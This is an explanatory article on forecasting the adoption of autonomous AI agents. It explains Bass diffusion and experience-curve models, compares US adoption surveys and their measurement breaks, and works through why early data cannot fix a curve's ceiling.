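# Forecasting the adoption of autonomous AI agents with diffusion and experience-curve models

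## What an adoption forecast is and the two models behind it

An adoption forecast estimates what share of a population will be using a technology by a given date. The population may be firms, workers or tasks, and the forecaster has to define what counts as use, because "tried it once" and "relies on it every week" give very different counts. Forecasters often use two simple models. A diffusion curve describes how use spreads through the population over time, and the best known is the Bass model of 1969. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as its makers produce more of it, a pattern that the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright reported in 1936. Both models were developed for physical goods such as airplanes and television sets. Autonomous AI agents are software that changes every few months, so it is an open question how much of the models' track record applies to them.

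### What an autonomous agent is

An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, choosing the steps itself, with little or no human approval. If a company's web application has a bug, a chatbot shown the faulty code suggests a correction, and a programmer pastes it in, runs the tests and puts the new version online. An agent given the bug report searches the code, edits the files, runs the tests, reads the failures, tries again and releases the fix itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, points out that harm from chatbots often happens through a person acting on their output, while agents can cause harm directly.

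There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. To enter the index, a product had to manage at least three tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) without step-by-step instructions, and it needed write access to a computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) more loosely defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, reserves "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over longer periods. The definition above is stricter than most of these about human approval. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, so a forecaster who uses a count based on Anthropic's definition to measure autonomous agents will start too high.

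### Why anyone forecasts their use

People often don't use a technology to the full extent of its capabilities, so a forecast of what agents can do is not enough to predict their adoption. In early 2026, Anthropic found that users gave its coding agent less autonomy than the underlying models could handle. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on its public interface, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic interpreted these findings as signs that agent adoption was in its early days. A starker case is the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which was meant to replace QWERTY but never spread, although the sociologist Everett Rogers, who made it a stock example, thought it was more efficient.

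People who plan for safety need to know how many agents will be in use, and in which fields, because oversight takes time to prepare. Anthropic argues that it will require new infrastructure for monitoring agents after their release, and somebody has to build that infrastructure before agents are widely used. Regulators face a harder version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment with nominees from more than 30 countries, calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may be exposed to serious harm. An adoption forecast can give regulators some idea of how long they can wait, though it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

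Labour ministries also want to know when adoption will happen. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found notable but uneven use of general-purpose AI by workers, usually on a narrow range of tasks. Several of the studies it drew on found no discernible effect on total employment or wages. This could mean that AI has little effect on jobs or that adoption is still too low for an effect to show, and an adoption curve is one way to tell which. Forecasts also matter for computing capacity, because data-centre builders commit money years before customers arrive and can build too much or too little.

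### The S-curve

A graph of the number of adopters over time usually looks like a stretched S. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Rogers explained this shape by differences among people. A few innovators adopt first, followed by early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and finally the laggards. The table shows an invented case in which 600 of 1,000 firms will eventually use agents.

| Year | New adopters | Total adopters | Mark on the curve |
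|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | slow start |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | slow start |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | slow start |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | slow start |
| 5 | 20 | 34 | takeoff |
| 6 | 46 | 80 | |
| 7 | 90 | 170 | |
| 8 | 140 | 310 | inflection point |
| 9 | 120 | 430 | |
| 10 | 80 | 510 | |
| 11 | 50 | 560 | |
| 12 | 25 | 585 | |
| 13 | 10 | 595 | close to the ceiling of 600 |

The slow start can last for years. The usual explanation is that the product is still too expensive. Agarwal and Bayus, in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, put more weight on quality. They argue that the first commercial versions are primitive, and that sales rise once new firms enter and the product gets better. Either explanation could apply to agents.

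Takeoff is the first large jump in adoption, and it ends the slow start. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, a study of new household durables, Golder and Tellis define it as the first year in which a product's sales growth crosses a threshold that depends on how large sales already are. Sales rose by over 400% on average at takeoff, about the same as the jump from 4 new adopters to 20 in the table. For 16 categories launched after the Second World War, takeoff came six years after introduction on average, when penetration (the share of the market that already had the product) was only 1.7%.

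The inflection point is the moment when adoption grows fastest. In the table that is year 8, with 140 new adopters. After that, the total still rises, but by less each year. The ceiling is the level at which adoption levels off. It can be lower than the whole population, and here 400 firms never adopt. On the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, the inflection point falls at exactly half the ceiling, and on a Bass curve it falls somewhat lower.

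Popular writing tends to use "inflection point" for the moment when a line turns sharply upward, which is the takeoff. This confusion can cause large forecasting errors. Suppose an analyst calls the jump in year 5 the inflection point, knowing that an inflection point sits near half the ceiling. With 34 adopters so far, the analyst will put the ceiling at about 70 firms, when it is really 600. The opposite mistake is to take the record growth of year 8 for a takeoff and expect growth to keep accelerating, although the total can no longer double.

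People also use "taken off" loosely. Anthropic wrote in a later report on its coding agent that agentic coding "has taken off", and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. That is fast growth, but a doubling doesn't show where on the curve it happened. In the table, the total at least doubles in year 2, well before takeoff, and again in years 5, 6 and 7. Golder and Tellis tied their threshold to the base level of sales because even a large percentage rise may not be the takeoff when sales are tiny.

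### The Bass model

In 1966, when Frank Bass was a marketing professor at Purdue University, sales of colour television sets were booming in the United States and the industry expected the growth to continue. His back-of-the-envelope model predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at around seven million sets or a little less. Manufacturers had built capacity for fourteen million. According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile that draws heavily on Bass's own recollections, some people on Wall Street were "especially nasty" about the forecast. Sales did peak in 1968, though the profile gives no figure for that year, and some of the manufacturers went out of business. Bass published the model as *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), with tests on eleven products. Its basic assumption is that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others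 have already bought. Some people adopt on their own, for instance because of advertising, and others adopt because they see or hear from earlier buyers.

The Bass model has three parameters: a coefficient p for the strength of independent adoption, a coefficient q for the strength of imitation, and the ceiling, m. The forecaster estimates them from early sales or borrows them from older products. The model then gives the number of new adopters in every period, including the date and height of the peak, which is the inflection point of the total. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe it as Rogers's theory put into mathematics. Total adoption follows an S-curve if imitation is the stronger force; otherwise, sales are highest on the first day and only decline. Two limits matter for agents. The original model counts only first purchases, so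 a firm that hands an agent one task a month counts as much as a firm that hands over half its work. It also has no takeoff, because its curve climbs smoothly from the start. *Will It Ever Fly?* notes that researchers frequently begin their data at the takeoff. This leaves out the earlier years, which are the ones that someone forecasting a young technology is living through.

### The experience curve

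In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its number in the production sequence. The graphs looked straight on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, which means that each doubling of the number built cut the cost by the same percentage. His evidence was thin. Mishina reports in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series stopped short of 150 airplanes and the other short of 40. Much better data came with the war. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber at Boeing's main plant in Seattle, where direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The standard calculation gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling, although Mishina warns that the usual statistics for such a fit look better than they should. The name "experience curve"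 came later, from the Boston Consulting Group, which in 1968 told its clients that costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling, "in time without limit".

The experience-curve model uses records of unit cost and cumulative production (everything made so far) to estimate the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost each time cumulative production doubles. Clancy gives about 20% for solar panels. At that rate, a product that costs $10 today will cost $8 after one doubling, $6.40 after two and $5.12 after three. To say when the price will reach $5.12, the forecaster must also forecast production. Tests of the method usually skip that step. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, but assumed that future production was known. It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost comes from learning.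 Cumulative production and the scale of production tend to rise together, so learning is hard to separate from the ordinary savings of a bigger factory, and a lower price may itself attract buyers who push production up. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the pattern is one of the best documented in economics but finds too little direct evidence that organisational learning produces it. The cause may not matter much for a forecast of business as usual, but it matters a great deal to anyone proposing to subsidise production to bring the cost down.

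### Putting the two together

It is natural to combine the two models because each supplies something the other lacks. The experience curve needs a forecast of production, which for agents is the amount of work done. That depends on the number of adopters and how much work each hands over. The plain Bass model does not include price, although a fall in cost may well bring in adopters who had held back. But errors can multiply when the models are combined. For example, spending on agents is the number of adopters times the tasks per adopter times the cost per task. If each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of 1.5, the total is too low by a factor of about 3.4.

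Anyone judging such a forecast therefore wants to know whether the curves fit the adoption of past technologies, and whether they predicted it in advance, which is a much harder test. The first four rows of the table, for example, fit a curve with a ceiling of 100 firms about as well as one with a ceiling of 600. It also helps to know which early signals have changed before adoption did, and how large the error becomes when several trends depend on one another.

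Forecasters first define the population and what counts as use, then find counts that match those definitions. They fit a diffusion curve to the counts, check which of its parameters the data can determine, and take the others from earlier technologies that resemble agents closely enough. Next, they estimate the price of agents' work per finished task and project it forward with an experience curve. They combine the cost and adoption estimates, carrying the errors through to the forecast. They then monitor signals that have preceded rises in adoption and revise the forecast when those signals change. When the forecast date arrives, they score the forecast against what happened and against what a much simpler rule would have predicted.

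## Deciding what counts as adoption and gathering the data

At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the US labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, takes these figures from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out to firms every two weeks; the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals; and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives. None of these surveys counts autonomous agents separately, but the differences between the figures show how much the adoption rate depends on what the forecaster counts.

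Estimates of when half of the United States will have adopted AI can differ by at least three years, depending on what is counted. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of use (the share that uses AI divided by the share that doesn't) grow by the same percentage every year and reach 1 at the halfway point. According to the Census readings in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds therefore rose from 0.21 to 0.33, and at that pace they will reach 1 around the end of 2028. Among workers, the share rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, which puts the halfway point around October 2026. Measured by where people work, the country had passed the halfway point before November 2025.

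The choice of curve matters less here. Growth on the Gompertz curve, another S-curve, starts to slow at a lower level of adoption than on the logistic curve. Fitted to the same two Census readings with the same ceiling, the Gompertz curve gives a date of mid-2029 for firms, about seven months later than the logistic curve does. A different ceiling would matter far more, since with a ceiling of 40% adoption would never reach the level being forecast. But the ceiling is a share of some population, so the forecaster has to choose the population first.

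### What each unit misses

The number of firms with any use is the easiest measure of adoption, and the longest data series use it, but it counts light and heavy users the same. One remedy is to count only firms with more extensive use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that asked respondents whether their organizations were experimenting with agents, piloting them or scaling them. Among organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share with any use of agents, experiments included, rose only from 70% to 73%. A forecaster who counts any use would conclude that adoption among large organizations is close to a plateau, while one who counts scaling would see rapid growth. At smaller organizations, scaling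 stayed at 22%. However, "scaling" is a matter of judgement, and two managers at the same firm might answer differently.

Counting the workers who use AI picks up use that a firm's management may not know about or think worth reporting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) analysed a special set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–26. It found that workers used AI for some of their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. However, a survey of workers can miss work done by agents, because an agent that processes invoices overnight, for example, may have no regular user. Such surveys will miss more of this work as agents become more autonomous.

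A task completed without human approval is the unit that best fits the definition of an autonomous agent. Surveys can't easily measure this, and the closest available data are the usage records of AI laboratories. In Anthropic's records, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, but the share of tasks that agents completed alone can't be calculated from that figure, because one task may need hundreds of calls. The share would be zero if people stepped in once during every task, and it could be well above 27%, the share of calls with no apparent human involvement, if they stepped in only on a few very long tasks. A laboratory would have to publish the figure by task, and it would cover only that laboratory's customers.

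Tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and vendors bill for, are easy for a laboratory to count exactly. But they measure effort, so the count can fall as the technology improves and agents finish the same job with fewer tokens. People can also inflate the count. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 41% of business leaders said they would consider "token-maxxing", which means using incentives and leaderboards to reward employees for using more tokens.

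Spending records don't rely on anyone's memory or interpretation. The payments company Ramp uses its customers' records to calculate an index of how many firms pay for AI. More than half did by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers may not be typical, and the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. It also doesn't show how much a firm uses what it pays for. Total spending would be a poor measure of that when prices are falling, because spending stays the same if the price per task halves and the number of tasks doubles.

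### A jump that was not growth

The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023. At that time, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By October 2025, the share had risen to about 10%. On November 17, the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the next reading was 17.3%.

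Hardly any of that jump was new adoption. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick and colleagues attribute it to firms that were already using AI in marketing, administration, finance and other functions that the old question didn't cover. The rewording added about seven percentage points at once, as much as actual growth added over the next ten and a half months.

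An analyst who joined the two series would see adoption multiply by 2.5 between October 2025 and October 2026. At the same growth rate, adoption would reach about 60% in October 2027. The readings under the new question alone show growth of about 49% a year, which gives about 37% for the same month. The analyst would probably also date the takeoff to November 2025, the month of the first large jump in the joined series.

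Multiplying all the old readings by a constant to repair the break can produce large errors, as Bick and colleagues' European comparison shows. In the EU, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. From that relationship and the US reading of about 7% in early 2025, they estimated that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. October's 10% would have implied 45%, but the reading under the new question was 17%, so the American ratio was about 1.7. Allen found that the new wording raised the reading by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A constant that is right for the average firm in November 2025 may therefore be wrong for 2023, when the mix of industries using AI may have been different.

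Poleg's *Firms using AI* plots the two wordings as separate series, which is the safest choice for a chart. A model can use both by fitting one growth rate to the whole period and letting the level shift when the wording changed. This assumes that the new wording changed the count but not its growth rate. The assumption looks reasonable here because, by Allen's figures, the odds of use grew by about 75% in the last full year of the old wording and by about 66% a year under the new one.

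The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The question also has new examples, including coding and virtual agents for customer service. The last reading before the change was 24.6%, and the next two were 24.2% and, for the two weeks to November 1, 25.0%. There is no visible jump this time, but two readings are too few to rule out a small one.

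Noise can also be mistaken for a trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at firms with 250 or more employees appeared to slip from around 14% to 12%. Firms of that size supply only about 2% of the responses, or roughly 440 per survey. Willison found that AI use at these firms, measured with the new question, rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, so the dip did not mean that adoption had peaked. The Bureau sends each survey to a sixth of its sample of 1.2 million businesses, so averaging six surveys in a row, as Willison does, covers the whole sample once and removes some of the noise.

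### Why surveys of the same months give 18% and 69%

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. In almost the same months, the Census Bureau found 18%. Part of the difference is that three of the four countries are not the United States, but this doesn't help, because the American figure was higher than the average. It comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and it is the 78% at the start of this section. (Before weighting, the American figure happens to be 69.4%, which is easy to confuse with the four-country average.)

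Allen thinks the biggest reason is probably which firms the surveys reach and how they count them. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about 27% of the workforce. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, so its figure mostly describes small businesses. The executive survey draws more of its sample from larger firms, which use AI more, and weights each answer by the firm's number of employees.

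When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, a factor of about 1.8. The 32% and 78% figures both describe the share of US employment at firms that use AI, but they still differ by a factor of about 2.4, so most of the original gap must come from something other than weighting.

The wording of the questions may well explain part of the gap between the surveys. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about AI. Executives were given a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and such a list can remind people of things they wouldn't have thought of as AI. If only text generation with large language models counts, the 78% falls to 54%. Allen also suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure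 to report that they use AI. Less of the gap comes from respondents who don't know whether their firm uses AI. About 10–11% of Census respondents gave that answer, and even if all of their firms used AI, the unweighted figure would stay below 30%. Nobody has yet asked both samples the same question, which would settle how much each reason contributes.

Both figures are valid. The Census figure is the better base for forecasting how many businesses will use AI, and the employment-weighted figure is better for forecasting how many people will work at a business that uses it. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on workers' access to AI tools.

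### Surveys that ask about agents

McKinsey's survey defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". This is close to the definition of an autonomous agent but doesn't specify whether a person approves the steps. The survey also covers an unusual set of organizations. At those with less than $1 billion in revenue, 22% of respondents reported scaling agents, while in the Census data the share of firms that had used AI of any kind, even once, was barely higher. The survey's 2026 level therefore can't represent American business as a whole, though the year-to-year change may still be informative. So far there are only two readings for agents, which is too few to show the shape of an adoption curve.

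KPMG has surveyed US business leaders every quarter, always at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the share of companies deploying agents rose from 11% to 33% to 42% over the first three quarters of 2025, then fell to 26% in the fourth. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) denied that leading companies were pulling back. Steve Chase, who leads the firm's AI work, said leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". If so, the count fell because respondents interpreted the same wording more narrowly, the reverse of the Census break.

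The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The next reading was 55%, so if leaders had permanently tightened their definitions, deployment must have more than doubled in a single quarter. A change in who answered seems at least as likely. Only 130 people took part in the fourth-quarter survey, so sampling error alone is about eight points in either direction. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 53%, which KPMG rightly treated as no change. For the third quarter, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) gives 62%, but for companies "deploying or developing" agents. A company that is still developing its first agent hasn't adopted one, so this figure shouldn't be plotted on the same line as the others until the survey question has been checked.

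The table sets out the main series.

| Series | Who is in it | Test of use | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | about 20,000 US firms per survey | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, to November 1, 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000–6,000 people in the US | generative AI used for one's job | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 US executives | any of seven AI technologies at the firm | 78%, weighted by employment, November 2025 |
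| Yotzov and colleagues | nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | AI in use at the firm | 69%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Ramp AI Index | businesses that use Ramp | a payment to an AI company | more than half, September 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents | agents at the scaling stage in at least one function | 40% at large organizations, 22% at smaller ones, May–June 2026 |
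| KPMG | 204 US leaders at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | agents deployed | 53%, April–May 2026 |

### Use, depth and output

All the figures in the table measure whether somebody uses AI, but measures of how much they use it are usually much lower. In November 2025, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Use of agents is also limited. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at large organizations reported having agents at scale somewhere, but no more than 12% of respondents reported having them at scale in any single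 business function.

Depth also needs its own forecast because it doesn't have to grow along with adoption. Over the year to November 2025, daily use at work grew by 32% and any use by 31%, so the share of users who were daily users stayed at about three in ten. Nearly all the growth came from new users. With agents, depth could grow even if people don't use them more often, since a person who starts one agent a day can move on to starting ten.

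Activity can grow much faster than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A forecaster using the 180% figure to estimate releases would put them at 2.8 times their old level instead of 1.3, more than double the actual number. Writing code is only one step in producing a release, and the other steps may not have become faster.

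Surveys of firms show a similar gap. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years. A forecaster therefore can't infer output from an adoption curve. These answers don't prove that AI had no effect, because an executive may not notice a small one, and much of that three-year period came before AI was widely used.

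### A checklist for the data

None of the series above is ideal for modelling agents. The Census series is long, frequent and large, but it covers all AI. The McKinsey and KPMG surveys ask about agents, but one has two readings and the other swings too much from quarter to quarter. Before fitting a curve, a forecaster should check the following:

- **Population.** The series counts the same thing as the forecast, whether that is firms, workers or tasks. If it covers only large companies or one vendor's customers, the forecast does too.
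- **Test of use.** The question has a time window, such as the last two weeks, and a threshold that respondents can't easily reinterpret. For autonomous agents, it also establishes whether a person approves the steps.
- **Wording.** Every reading comes from the same question with the same examples. After a change, the forecaster starts a new series or lets the level shift in the model.
- **Weights.** All readings count firms equally, or all weight them by employment.
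- **Sample size.** The margin of error on a share is at most about one divided by the square root of the number of responses. That is nine points for 130 responses and less than one for 20,000. Growth between readings should be larger than this.
- **Length.** The series has more readings than the curve has parameters, preferably many more, and some of them come from before the takeoff.
- **Dates.** Each reading carries the date of the period it describes, which can be weeks or months before publication.
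- **Depth.** A separate series measures how much work adopters hand over, so that the forecaster doesn't have to assume that it stays constant.

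## Fitting a Bass curve and checking what early data can settle

Until adoption has passed its inflection point, Bass curves with very different ceilings can fit the same adoption figures almost equally well. A fitted curve usually passes close to the data, so a close fit is not enough to make it a good forecast. The forecaster also has to work out how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the choice of curve.

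### The Bass and logistic equations

In the Bass model, a firm that hasn't adopted yet becomes more likely to do so as others adopt. As an equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, dF/dt is its growth rate, and 1 − F is the fraction who have not yet adopted. As before, p is the strength of independent adoption, q is the strength of imitation and m is the ceiling, so m × F is the number of firms that have adopted.

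Suppose 600 firms will eventually adopt agents, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 per year, and 100 firms have adopted so far. F is then one sixth, and the other 500 firms are adopting at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38/6, or about 9.3% a year. That makes 47 new adopters a year, of which 15 adopt on their own and 32 because others have.

If nobody has adopted at time zero, the equation has this solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

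New adoption peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, q/p is 12.67, its logarithm is 2.54, and dividing by 0.41 gives a peak after about 6.2 years. By then 46% of the eventual adopters, or 276 firms, have adopted, and firms are adopting at a rate of 66 a year.

The logistic curve is the Bass curve with p set to zero, so that all adoption comes from imitation. Forecasters usually write it like this:

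y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the level of adoption, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and k is the growth rate, which corresponds to q. The curve can't start from zero because it assumes that people adopt only by following earlier adopters. The odds of use also grow by the same factor every year when the ceiling is below 100%, if the odds are defined as y/(L − y), the ratio of adopters to eventual adopters who haven't adopted yet.

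### Estimating the parameters

Forecasters usually estimate p, q and m by nonlinear least squares. A program starts with trial values and adjusts them until it can no longer reduce the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data points.

In Bass's model, the number of new adopters is a quadratic function of the total so far, with coefficients pm, q − p and −q/m. In 1969, he estimated these coefficients with an ordinary regression and solved for p, q and m. Langrené and colleagues report that this method tends to underestimate q. They also describe maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. It gives narrower error ranges if its assumptions about the data are right, but can otherwise give wrong estimates.

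Bass fitted his model to sales, which approximate new adopters. Surveys of agents count current users, so the curve to fit to them is the model's running total of adopters, which assumes that firms never give agents up. The Bass equation also needs a launch date. Agents developed gradually out of chatbots and have no obvious launch date, unlike television sets, and estimating one from the data adds a fourth unknown.

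Changes in one unknown can offset changes in another. The table shows three Bass curves calculated to agree in years 2 and 4. The middle curve is the example above.

| Ceiling (firms) | p | q | Total, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.054 | 0.538 | 20 | 51 | 92 | 140 | 291 | year 3.9 |
| 600 | 0.030 | 0.380 | 21 | 51 | 90 | 140 | 488 | year 6.2 |
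| 1,200 | 0.0155 | 0.324 | 22 | 51 | 90 | 140 | 682 | year 9.0 |

Over the first four years, the totals never differ by more than two firms, which is less than the error in almost any real count. By year 10, the highest total is more than twice the lowest. A forecaster in year 4 couldn't tell whether the peak had just passed or was five years away. An error in the ceiling can also make the estimated peak date wrong, even though the formula for that date doesn't contain the ceiling, because a fit with the wrong ceiling also has the wrong p and q.

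### Three forecasts from two readings

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 27% of large organizations were scaling agents in 2025 and 40% in 2026. These two readings can't determine a logistic curve, which has three unknowns, but if the forecaster assumes a ceiling, they determine the other two.

With a ceiling of 70%, the ratio of current to future adopters was 27/43, or 0.628, in 2025 and 40/30, or 1.333, in 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.123. If the ratio grows at the same rate for two more years, it will reach 1.333 × 2.123², or 6.01. The forecast for 2028 is therefore 70% × 6.01/7.01, or 60%. The table repeats the calculation for two other ceilings.

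| Assumed ceiling | Ratio in 2025 | Ratio in 2026 | Yearly factor | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27/23 = 1.17 | 40/10 = 4.00 | 3.41 | 47% | 49% |
| 70% | 27/43 = 0.63 | 40/30 = 1.33 | 2.12 | 52% | 60% |
| 100% | 27/73 = 0.37 | 40/60 = 0.67 | 1.80 | 55% | 68% |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one of them. They also differ on whether growth is speeding up. With a ceiling of 50%, the inflection point came before the 2025 survey. With 70% it came in early 2026, and with 100% it will come in early 2027.

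A logistic curve with any ceiling above 40% can pass through both points. If the ceiling can't exceed 100%, the logistic forecast for 2028 could be anywhere between 40% and 68%. An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, also passes through both points and gives 88%.

Sampling error widens the range further. Suppose the ceiling is known to be 100% but each reading could be off by two points. If the true shares were 29% and 38%, the forecast for 2028 would be 58%, and if they were 25% and 42%, it would be 77%. So a two-point error in each reading can change the forecast as much as choosing a ceiling of 100% instead of 50%.

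On a logistic curve, the unchanged 22% at smaller organizations can only be a ceiling, which would mean that adoption there has finished. A temporary pause or a chance result seems much more likely.

Another survey would help, but perhaps not enough to identify the ceiling. With ceilings of 50%, 70% and 100%, the forecasts for 2027 are 47%, 52% and 55%. The margin of error for McKinsey's whole sample is about 2.4 points, and it must be wider for large organizations alone. A result of 55% would count heavily against the 50% ceiling but would hardly separate 70% from 100%. By 2028 the forecasts for those two ceilings are eight points apart, and a survey of the same size could probably distinguish them.

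### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the problem to the logistic equation itself. In its original form it gives the speed of growth:

dy/dt = k × (1 − y/L) × y

The term in brackets slows growth as adoption approaches the ceiling, L, and is the only term that contains L. When adoption is at 2%, this damping term is 0.96 if the ceiling is 50% and 0.98 if it is 100%. To tell these apart, a forecaster would need to measure the growth rate to within about 2% and also know what it would have been without damping. Early data are therefore good for estimating k but almost useless for estimating L. Sandberg and colleagues cite work on a similar growth model in which, after the inflection point, the data determine the ceiling well but no longer determine the growth rate.

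In principle, three perfectly accurate readings are enough to determine an adoption curve if it is logistic, with damping that increases linearly from the start. Sandberg and colleagues consider curves that instead grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until adoption reaches 0.25, so even an infinite number of perfect readings before that point would not be enough to distinguish them. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to those readings would still get an estimate of the ceiling, but any certainty about it would come from the assumed formula rather than the data.

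In one simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, an infection spreads through two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. Two versions with different levels of immunity and incubation periods produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge strongly, because the early cases carry too little information about the larger group. Sandberg and colleagues compare this to technology, where early data come only from innovators and early adopters. If later adopters behave differently, forecasters can't estimate the ceiling from those data. McKinsey's two readings suggest that agents may have such a divide, since adoption rose quickly among large organizations but didn't change among smaller ones.

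Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits also often err by placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

### How large the bias is

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured this bias for the Bass model. They refitted the model to adoption data for twelve innovations as they added later observations. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%.

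One possible explanation was that the innovations didn't follow a Bass curve. To test this, they simulated data from a Bass curve, added noise and fitted the model again. The estimates shifted by about as much as they had for the innovations. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimates of the ceiling and p could be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier or adoption was further from the ceiling, and smaller when there were more observations.

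These errors matter less for planning peak capacity than for planning for the final number of users. In the example with 600 firms, errors of that size would give a ceiling of 480, a p of 0.024 and a q of 0.494. That ceiling is 120 firms too low, but the predicted peak would come after 5.8 years instead of 6.2, with 65 new adopters a year instead of 66.

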